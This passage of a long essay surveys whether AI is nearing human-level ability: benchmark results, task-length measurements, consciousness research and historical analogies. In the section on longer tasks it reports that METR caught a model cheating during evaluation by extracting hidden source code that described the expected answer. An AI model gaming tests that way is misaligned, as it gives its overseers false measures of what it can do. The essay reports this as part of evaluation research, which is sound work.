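Some of the gain may come from practice with this type of puzzle. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 was tested on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less there, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Nobody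 has published the same check for Astra.

Even with that doubt, a system's rise from 0.5% in March to human efficiency or better by September is evidence against the view that ARC-AGI-3 measures something only brains can do. ARC Prize calls Astra a step-change but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

### Longer tasks

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, compares people and machines by the length of the tasks they can finish, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to an AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer. They fit a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time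 at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these approximate 50% horizons:

| Model | Released | Time a person would need |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
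| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR can locate the point where an agent starts to fail only if the agent fails some of the tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. For this reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also matter more now. METR (2026) explained in March that a correction to the statistical model had lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

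Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted runs with cheating as failures.

In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results on much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Agents kept improving exponentially on tasks a program can check, but did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises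 a report by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Reliability at work

Most work is not as self-contained as the tasks used in tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents succeed at tasks the company's researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

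In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field may be as much as ten times faster. Accounting for that would still leave the test horizons three to four times longer than those for real work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

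Both sets of figures can be right. An agent that completes 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours can do some long tasks, but it still fails short ones more often than an employer would accept from a person. Reliability therefore matters as much as task length in judging whether AI has reached human level.

METR has also compared agents with people by cost. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and each 1% speedup costs roughly $2,500 of their work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve the record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster than the record. The agents were cheaper than people only for small improvements, up to a budget of about $3,300 at best.

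Stronger evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal measure of AI capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the change. Naam, who relays these findings, adds that two economists attribute much of the change to higher spending. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

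### Learning on the job and handling objects

A new employee usually becomes more useful over the first six months by learning on the job. A model can learn within one conversation, as Astra did within a game, but afterwards it normally keeps only what a program has saved for it. Changing its parameters to add new knowledge tends to damage old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

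In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a language model to rewrite a passage as study notes and then adjust its own parameters using the notes. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with about 33% when it trained on the passage alone. As it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. People also forget, but new training doesn't usually make them lose what they learned a week earlier.

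Developers mostly avoid the problem by giving models files of notes to consult. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 included its own shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves. Using notes works over a few hundred moves. It is much less clear whether notes can replace months of experience in one job, and the tests described so far are too short to show whether they can.

There is less evidence on physical skill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That figure covers only one task and comes with no human success rate for comparison. Human-level AI as defined here covers only cognitive tasks, so clumsy robots wouldn't rule it out. They would matter if other kinds of thinking require an understanding of physical objects, as LeCun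 believes.

### Where machines are ahead

Machines already outperform nearly everyone at some tasks that people find extremely hard. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned from mathematicians. The problems span so many specialities that few mathematicians, if any, could solve most of them. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. OpenAI claims that Astra scores 98%.

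Some results involve problems whose answers were not already known. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during security testing.

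The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's simple-looking games. How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, so neither result measures general ability. The successes were on tasks with clearly right or wrong results, such as writing proofs and finding security flaws, where developers can automatically reward a model for correct results over millions of attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that AI reasons well only when it has plenty of knowledge about a subject and an exact way to check its answers, and that human reasoning has no such limits. METR's results on judgement are consistent with the first claim, but the second is too strong because people also reason better about subjects they know.

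### Two explanations of the gap

Some researchers conclude that the brain has a learning method that AI lacks, though they disagree about what it is. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks fail outside the range of their training data and need explicit symbols and models of the world. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict events in the world rather than text. Steven Byrnes, who responded to Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power, expects human-level AI to come from an undiscovered algorithm more like the brain's. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, suspects that much of the brain's efficiency comes from a rich set of built-in reward signals, whereas a language model starts with little more than the goal of predicting the next token.

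If any of them is right, more training of the current kind may not be enough, and forecasts that extend current trends are too early. It's harder to say how much too early, because nobody can predict when a discovery will happen. Byrnes thinks that once somebody finds the missing algorithm, progress could be very fast and need fairly little computing power. The argument therefore supports a wider range of dates more than it supports any particular late date.

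Others reply that machines needn't learn as people do. A developer pays for training once and can then run any number of copies, so a ratio of 270,000 to 1 matters only where the data run out. Children also don't start from nothing, since evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, training a model corresponds to evolution and childhood combined. A person learning a new game should therefore be compared with a trained model learning the same game, and Astra needed fewer moves than people to do so.

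This reply is persuasive about language and games, but weaker for work that leaves little text behind and takes years to judge, such as running a company or choosing a research direction. Developers don't have a trillion examples of such work. Evolution didn't give people any either, beyond whatever general knowledge the genome can store, yet some people still learn to do it well.

A few results would help to decide between the two explanations:

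- Scores on a new kind of test on the day it comes out. ARC-AGI-3 scores were below 1% at launch and rose after developers had seen the format. If the next unfamiliar test starts near the human level, ordinary training is producing a general ability to learn. If every new test sends scores back towards zero, developers are probably filling gaps one at a time.
- Progress on judgement. METR can repeat its open-ended tasks with later models. Marcus and LeCun should expect mathematics and coding to keep pulling ahead of them, while the other side should expect the gap to close without a new method.
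- A long trial in one job. An employer could give a model and a new recruit the same work for six months, with no retraining by the developer, and compare how much each improves.
- A model that matches a twelve-year-old across many subjects after learning from no more than a child's experience. This would show that a more efficient method exists and can run on a computer. It would bring forecasts forward only if the method also improved the largest models, since those could reach human level first without it.

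## Research on consciousness and whether human-level AI needs it

Machines might fall short of human intelligence because they lack conscious experience. Nobody knows how brains produce such experience, so if intelligence depends on it, human-level AI may have to wait for a discovery that neuroscientists are far from making.

Researchers use "conscious" in two senses, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in 1995. Information is access conscious if a person can reason with it, act on it and report it. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as the pain of a scraped knee. Sentience is a matter of phenomenal consciousness. Some researchers think access and phenomenal consciousness are the same, while others think people can have experiences they can't report.

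### What people can do without awareness

Most of what the brain does happens without awareness. People recognise a face, follow the grammar of a sentence and keep their balance without noticing how they do it. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, researchers found that some neurological patients could respond correctly to things they had not consciously perceived or could not remember, according to *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*.

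The best-known example is blindsight, which can follow damage to the visual cortex. Patients say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can guess where an object is there better than chance. One man who had lost his visual cortex on both sides walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any, though he was not aware of seeing them. Some researchers suspect that such patients have a faint awareness that they find hard to describe.

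Unconscious processing also has limits. Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey asked a blindsight patient to name a position where a target had *not* appeared. He could do this for targets he saw, but for targets in his blind area he tended to name the position he was supposed to avoid. Delays also limit unconscious learning. People learn to blink at a tone that overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, whether or not they notice the connection. If about a second of silence separates the two, they generally learn only if they notice it.

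Awareness therefore seems to accompany flexible use of information, such as keeping it in mind or acting against a habit. These experiments can't show whether the experience causes this flexibility or merely accompanies the brain activity that does.

### The main theories

The theories disagree about what makes a brain state conscious:

- Global workspace theorists think the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all of them.
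- Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the power of a physical system to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Its supporters measure this with a quantity called phi.
- In recurrent processing theory, a single pass of signals from the eyes through the visual areas is unconscious. Experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones.
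- Theories based on bodily regulation trace experience to the brain's task of keeping a body alive. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that a basic sense of self comes from perceiving and predicting the body's condition, and that other experience rests on it.

The main dispute over which brain regions matter for consciousness concerns the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Global workspace theorists give it a central role in broadcasting, while supporters of integrated information theory place consciousness mainly in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex. Having many neurons is evidently not enough for consciousness, since the cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but people born without one are still conscious.

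### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate collaboration tested global neuronal workspace theory against integrated information theory. Supporters of both agreed in advance on the predictions and what would count as failure, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

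The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, while watching for particular targets. The team scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow across the whole brain. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and tracks rapid changes better than functional MRI. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

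| | Global workspace | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what a person sees | The prefrontal cortex must represent it | The back of the cortex represents it best, and prefrontal signals add nothing |
| Result | Partly confirmed | Confirmed |
| Activity while a picture is visible | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back that lasts as long as the picture |
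| Result | No second burst | Passed, with an exception |
| Synchrony between areas | Brief, between the prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects | Lasting, between those specialised areas and the earliest visual areas |
| Result | Absent in the planned analysis, present in a later one | Absent |

The missing second burst was the most serious failure for the workspace theory. The theory predicts a burst when a picture vanishes, because the viewer's experience changes and the workspace should update. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. Ten electrodes in visual areas did, so the method could detect the pattern. The prefrontal cortex also seemed to lack some of what people saw. Using prefrontal electrodes, a program could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time, compared with over 95% using electrodes at the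 back of the cortex. It could not tell from the prefrontal electrodes which way a face was pointing.

Integrated information theory's main failed prediction was lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex, where its supporters think connections specify what a person experiences. This evidence is limited because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas. As the theory predicted, activity in some places at the back lasted as long as the picture, but information about the direction a face was turned faded after half a second.

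Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and let both sides respond. Workspace theorists have since published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Others disputed whether the experiment tested the theories. In 2023, after early results had attracted publicity, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the theory's predictions about brain areas had little to do with its central ideas. The collaboration accepts that it could not directly test the mathematical core of either theory, and that theorists could keep the core and revise their predictions about brain areas.

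Another objection is that participants could see every picture clearly, so the experiment never compared conscious with unconscious perception. This matters less because the aim was to find predictions that failed. If a mechanism is necessary for consciousness, it should be present whenever someone plainly sees something. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests in monkeys and mice.

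Neuroscientists are evidently far from agreeing on a theory of consciousness. The Cogitate results also provide little evidence about machines, because a theory that is wrong about the prefrontal cortex can still be right about what any conscious system must do.

### Whether a computer could be conscious

Computational functionalists think that the right organisation of information processing is enough for consciousness, whether neurons or chips carry it out. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned this idea into a method for assessing AI. Scientific American's *If AI Becomes Conscious, Here’s How We Can Tell* explains that they assumed that functionalism is true and that theories based on brains apply to AI. They took a list of indicators from six theories. Those from the workspace theory, for example, are specialised modules, a workspace with limited capacity, broadcasting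 to every module, and a way for the workspace's current contents to influence what enters next.

On these assumptions, the more indicators a system has, the more likely it is to be conscious. The 2023 assessment found no strong candidate for consciousness among AI systems at the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. Members of the group updated the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), which presents the indicators as a way to inform estimates of the probability that a system is conscious. The Decoder's *Researchers identify potential indicators of consciousness in AI systems* lists theories of agency and embodiment among the sources of indicators, so the method takes some account of the body.

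In 2025 Seth argued for biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. He thinks people expect intelligent machines to be conscious partly because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans. A computer can run the same program on different hardware, but what a brain does cannot be cleanly separated from what it is made of. Its cells constantly maintain themselves, and Seth suspects that experience arises from this. If so, a simulated brain might not be conscious, just as a simulated storm is not wet. The argument gives reasons to doubt functionalism, but nobody has shown which property of living cells produces experience.

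Integrated information theory separates consciousness from intelligence. It holds that consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, not on the program. Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and Christof Koch argue that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a human brain perfectly, so it could be highly intelligent without experience. The theory also allows consciousness without intelligence. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a simple grid of logic gates could have a higher phi, the theory's measure of consciousness, than a brain, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. This may be why the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, reads the theory as potentially favorable to machine consciousness. He says it implies that some AI systems are already slightly conscious and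 that engineers could easily build very conscious ones.

### A workspace in a language model

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something like a global workspace had formed inside the company's language model Claude. They looked for patterns of internal activity that the model was ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the words the model produced, immediately and later in the text. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to separate the model's general readiness to say a word from the word's use in one particular sentence. The resulting set of patterns, which they call the J-space, accounts for less than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity.

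The researchers had selected these patterns only because the model could report them, but the model also used them in its reasoning. As Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49. When Claude was answering a question about legs, the team replaced the pattern for "ant" with the one for "spider", and the answer changed from 6 to 8. In another test, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the team replaced "Spanish" with "French". Claude then said the language was French and the old currency was the franc, but it kept writing in Spanish.

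The model could therefore write in the right language without the J-space, but needed it to answer questions about the language. When the team blocked the J-space altogether, the model could still hold a conversation but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

Two tests resemble the human experiments on awareness. In the first, the team gave the model a passage that implied France without naming it. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to name France when told to avoid it. The blindsight patient failed in much the same way. In the second test, which was preliminary, blocking the J-space made it harder for the model to learn that one word predicted another when other words came between them, but not when the two words were adjacent.

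Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, suggested tests of this kind. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they call the discovery a landmark. They think entering a workspace is all there is to being conscious of something, so they take the finding as evidence of a degree of machine consciousness. They also list large differences between Claude and people: Claude has no body, keeps no lasting memory of a conversation in its parameters, and lacks the self-sustaining activity of a resting brain.

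Butlin, Long, Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett are more cautious in the same commentary. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. They are less sure that these form one unified stream, and the researchers did not find the separate modules that a workspace is supposed to connect. The method may also exaggerate how widely the patterns are broadcast, because it selects them for their influence on later output.

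The experiments do not show that Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. Butlin and colleagues point out that workspace theory was built to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states in people. The theory may therefore leave out something consciousness needs, such as a living body, because a feature present in both kinds of state cannot explain the difference between them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on another model, which makes it less likely that they are peculiar to Claude but does not help settle whether Claude has experiences.

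### Whether ignorance about consciousness delays human-level AI

Human-level AI is defined by what it can do. If a system can do every cognitive task without being conscious, developers don't need to understand consciousness to build it, and the state of consciousness research is no reason to forecast a later date for it.

The strongest case that intelligence needs feeling starts from the limits of unconscious processing. People seem unable to use information freely when they are not aware of it, and using information freely is a large part of intelligence. Emotion may matter as well. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who had surgery for a tumour that had damaged his frontal lobes. Elliot's intelligence scores stayed high and he could list his options and their likely results, but he felt little about any of them and could not make everyday decisions or keep a job.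 Feelings may let people compare things with no common measure, such as an interesting project and a secure salary, or sense that an idea is unpromising before they can say why. Current AI does worst on open-ended tasks that require judgement, which one might expect a lack of feeling to impair.

This is a reasonable argument that intelligence needs something to do the job that feelings do in people, but it doesn't show that the signals have to be felt. A chess program uses a number to judge which of two very different positions is better, and nobody thinks it needs feelings to do this. Elliot lost both the brain signals and the feelings, so his case can't show whether the signals would have been enough without the feelings.

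AI's record also counts against a general need for sentience. AI systems have solved research problems in mathematics and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. Either they did this without sentience, in which case those tasks don't require it, or training made them sentient before anyone understood how. In both cases, developers made progress without understanding consciousness. For example, flexible reasoning in Claude does seem to depend on something like conscious access, but the structure involved, called the J-space, emerged from training rather than being designed.

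Someone could still argue that the remaining tasks need conscious experience. To conclude that this will delay human-level AI, they would also have to show that developers are unlikely to produce such experience through training or ordinary engineering. The main theories of consciousness don't support both claims together. Workspace theorists may agree that flexible thought needs conscious access, but they think machines can have it. Seth and the supporters of integrated information theory doubt that conventional computers can be conscious, but they think intelligence can exist without consciousness.

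*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies 14 objections to the idea that digital computers could be conscious. Only three concern what outputs a system can produce from its inputs. One is that consciousness requires an ability no computer program can have. The other 11 concern how the system produces its outputs or its physical makeup, including its electromagnetic fields or quantum properties. Someone could accept any of those 11 and still expect a computer to match people at every cognitive task.

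Some strong defenders of human feeling do not predict that lacking it will limit AI's performance. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that only creatures with a nervous system can develop reliable ethics, because only they know what suffering is like. He still expects that AI may surpass people on almost every measure. He questions whether anyone should trust such a system to lead, and that question would remain serious after human-level AI arrived.

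### If "full AI" has to be sentient

Some people would not call a machine fully human-level unless it could also feel. Without an accepted test for sentience, nobody could tell whether a forecast based on that definition had come true.

Suppose that in 2035 a system running on ordinary chips can do every cognitive task a person can, and has a workspace with all the features Dehaene and Naccache look for. They would probably call it conscious. Tononi would say the chips have the wrong physical structure, and Seth would doubt it because the system isn't alive. They could all still agree on every fact about its behaviour and its program. A forecast of conscious human-level AI in 2035 would therefore be right by one theory and too early by another, and further tests of the system's abilities would not settle the disagreement.

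Asking the system wouldn't settle the matter either. Language models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, so they can produce similar descriptions whether or not they have experiences themselves. Developers can also train them to claim or deny consciousness. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes an attempt to get around this with a kind of lie detector that examines a model's internal activity. The results suggested that models were sincere when they said they were conscious and lying when they denied it. But a model that has learned human ways of talking about minds might give the same result without feeling anything.

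The indicator method gives at most a probability, and only to people who accept its assumptions. It can help in deciding how carefully to treat an AI system that might suffer, but it can't show whether a forecast came true. According to Schwitzgebel, the philosopher David Chalmers estimated in 2023 that there was about a 25% chance of conscious AI within a decade. If the theories are still in dispute in 2033, nobody will be able to say whether AI has become conscious.

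A forecaster could ask instead when most consciousness researchers will say that some AI system is sentient. A survey could answer that question, but researchers might reach that view long before or long after the first AI system became sentient.

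## Arguments from evolution and engineering about how hard the brain is to match

Experiments can show what brains and machines do now, but not how long engineers will take to close the gap. To estimate that, people usually compare AI with something whose history they know better, such as brain science, aircraft or evolution.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him, published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review. They were responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would be useless without the right software, which nobody could write without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They thought this understanding would come late because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated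 theories as they go deeper into a natural system, which slows them down. They called this the complexity brake, in a passage reproduced in a set of notes called *Existential risk from AI*. Their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), was that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

Kurzweil (2011) replied the same month in *Kurzweil responds*, where he complained that Allen had borrowed the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book without answering its arguments. One of these is that models often get simpler at a higher level. The physics of a single transistor is complicated, but a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers is easy to model, because the model only has to multiply. Kurzweil also argued that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit in the brain.

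Neuroscience partly supports both men. Biologists still can't emulate a worm with 302 neurons, as one would expect from the brake, but very simple model neurons were enough to predict how a fly feeds and grooms.

The weaker part of Allen's argument is the assumption that AI has to wait for a theory of cognition. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected within days that people can model systems they don't understand. He had brain scans in mind, which have not yet produced such a model, but the training of neural networks has since supported his point. *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, an interview by Mounk, discusses the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, whose organisers expected to describe human thought precisely and then program it. Wright thinks developers turned out not to need such a description. They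 don't fully understand the resulting systems either. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, an AI researcher, tells Mounk that how a trained network works inside is still a mystery.

The steam engine is an older precedent. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that steam engines worked long before anyone understood the underlying mechanics. Thomas Newcomen built one in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first real theory of their efficiency until 1824.

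Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, published soon after the release of ChatGPT, makes a more careful version of Allen's argument. It concedes that carmakers did not study the physiology of horses, and that AGI might come from networks quite unlike a brain. But it suggests that progress may stall without theories of how brain circuits produce language, complex reasoning and memory. AI has since improved a great deal at language and much of reasoning without these theories. It has improved less at learning on the job, so the warning could still prove right about memory.

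Allen and Greaves were also right that conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive on schedule, but this is a reason to be uncertain about when human-level AI will arrive, rather than to expect it later. As AI Impacts points out, Allen gave no measure of progress in either field that would show whether 2045 was too soon.

### Birds and aircraft

In his 2021 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo reaches his view that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about AI in three steps:

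1. Evolution would have made the brain complex and efficient even if a much simpler design, with ten times as many neurons, could do the same things.
2. The brain would therefore look about the same to us whether human-level AI was easy or hard to build.
3. An observation that is equally likely in both cases is no evidence for either.

The third step is ordinary probability. Suppose someone initially thinks the easy and hard cases are equally likely, and that the brain was certain to look complex in the hard case and 95% likely to look complex in the easy one. Seeing its complexity should lower their probability for the easy case only from 50% to about 49%.

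The argument depends mostly on its first step, for which Kokotajlo gives several reasons. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even more difficult, so evolution favours clever tricks that save neurons. A longer childhood would provide more experience but also more chances to be eaten, so evolution favours instincts. Evolution tests millions of individuals anyway, so fine-tuning takes almost no extra resources. Much of the brain's structure may also serve to make animals want food, safety and offspring rather than to make them intelligent.

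He illustrates the argument by imagining the same debate about flying machines in the late 1800s:

| | Brains and AI | Birds and aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The hopeful view | Brains are large neural networks, so large artificial networks could be intelligent | Birds are winged creatures that push through the air, so winged machines could fly |
| What has to improve | The size of networks and how long they train | The power of engines relative to their weight |
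| Missing biological detail | Glia, neurotransmitters, new neurons | Air moving through feathers, small eddies that birds sense, regrowth |
| An unexplained ability | Learning from little data | Soaring without flapping, steering without crashing |
| Evolution's effort | Billions of generations | Billions of generations |

The doubter's points about birds were mostly true, but the Wright brothers still flew in 1903. Kokotajlo guessed that the main constraint had been the power-to-weight ratio of engines, then had an assistant collect historical data to check. The ratio had risen for decades, and it matched that of bird muscle at about the time powered flight began. The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram. Kokotajlo concludes that insight determined who flew first but did not determine the decade in which it happened.

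But power alone was not enough. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine about four times as powerful as the Wrights' and only a little heavier. His aircraft crashed into the Potomac twice in 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights succeeded. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's view, because he claims only that more power makes it easier to find a design that works, not that it makes a bad design work.

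Engineers built aircraft long before scientists understood how birds fly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Geometric Analysis Reveals How Birds Mastered Flight* (2022), the first theoretical groundwork for how flying animals stay stable appeared in 2001, and researchers still found major gaps after that. Allen and Greaves used birds as an example, arguing correctly that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, but engineers did not need such a simulation to build aircraft.

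Kokotajlo calls the history of flight weak evidence about AI, and there are good reasons to give it no more weight than that. Anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground and landed safely, and one ratio, that of an engine's power to its weight, did much to determine when this became possible. Intelligence covers many abilities, and making a network larger or training it more may not improve them all together. Machines that solve research problems in mathematics still do badly at tasks that require judgement.

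Flight may also be a convenient choice of example. The sun shows that nuclear fusion works, and in the 1950s John Lawson set out the conditions a reactor has to meet, but seventy years later no fusion power station supplies electricity. Nobody has counted how often engineers match nature soon after reaching a key threshold, and Kokotajlo says he would like to see such a study.

*Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. The Wright brothers spent a long time studying birds, and their aircraft used wings too. If AI is similar, engineers may need a few central ideas from biology, even though they can ignore most of its detail.

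A more serious problem for the comparison is that aircraft still cannot do everything birds do. No aircraft can perch on a twig, find its own fuel, heal a torn wing and raise young. This hardly matters for Kokotajlo's conclusion, because he was writing about transformative AI, which could change the world while being worse than people at many things. Human-level AI would have to match people at those things too, so it is closer to an aircraft that can do everything a bird can. Engineers have not built one in more than 120 years, but they have had little reason to try, whereas AI companies are trying to match people at all kinds of work. Still, his argument is better evidence that AI will soon be very powerful than that it will soon match people at everything.

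Kokotajlo also explains how to repair the argument he attacks. Its defenders need to name a particular property of the brain and show both that AI needs it and that developers won't find it soon after their networks are large enough. His best candidate is learning from little data. Running a company or leading an army offers few examples to learn from, and a system that needed many would make damaging mistakes. If larger networks still need more data than people do, and decades of research have not fixed this, another decade might not either. He thought this was a good argument but did not accept it, partly because he had not checked its claims. Later in 2021, a program called EfficientZero learned a set of Atari games from about two hours of play each and did better than the typical human tester, so data efficiency can improve quickly, at least in games.

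### What fits in the genome

Kurzweil's reply to Allen relied on a limit to how much design the brain can inherit. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. To pick out one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so even a list that gave only the target of each of 10¹⁴ synapses would need:

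10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times the size of the genome, so the genome can't contain a wiring list. It must contain rules by which neurons grow, connect and learn. A worm's genome has room for a wiring list, because the worm's roughly 7,000 synapses would take up about 8 kilobytes at 9 bits each, and the genome holds about 25 megabytes.

In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil estimated that the useful part of the genome comes to 23 million bytes after removing repetition, less than Microsoft Word. His later figure was 50 million bytes, according to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He attributed half of this to the brain and equated that half with a million lines of code.

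P. Z. Myers, a developmental biologist, attacked this reasoning in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. The genome specifies proteins, and the brain results from those proteins interacting with one another, with cells and with the environment over years of growth, so the genome does not contain a blueprint of the brain. In Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), he adds that working from the genome would also require understanding the machinery that reads it, and that even this would not be enough. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome, so the two agree on that point.

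Myers's objection refutes the figure of a million lines of code, because the genome relies on the chemistry of living cells, just as a short program can rely on an enormous library. The limit on inherited information mostly still holds. An egg cell passes on other molecules besides DNA, but nobody has found anything in it like a list of 10¹⁴ connections. Most of an adult brain's detail must therefore come from growth, chance and experience, much as most of a trained network's detail comes from its data.

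The limit does not show that the rules are easy to find. A modern encryption key fits in 32 bytes, but no computer could find one by trying every possibility. Whether there is a quicker way to find the brain's rules depends on facts about intelligence that can't be inferred from the size of the genome.

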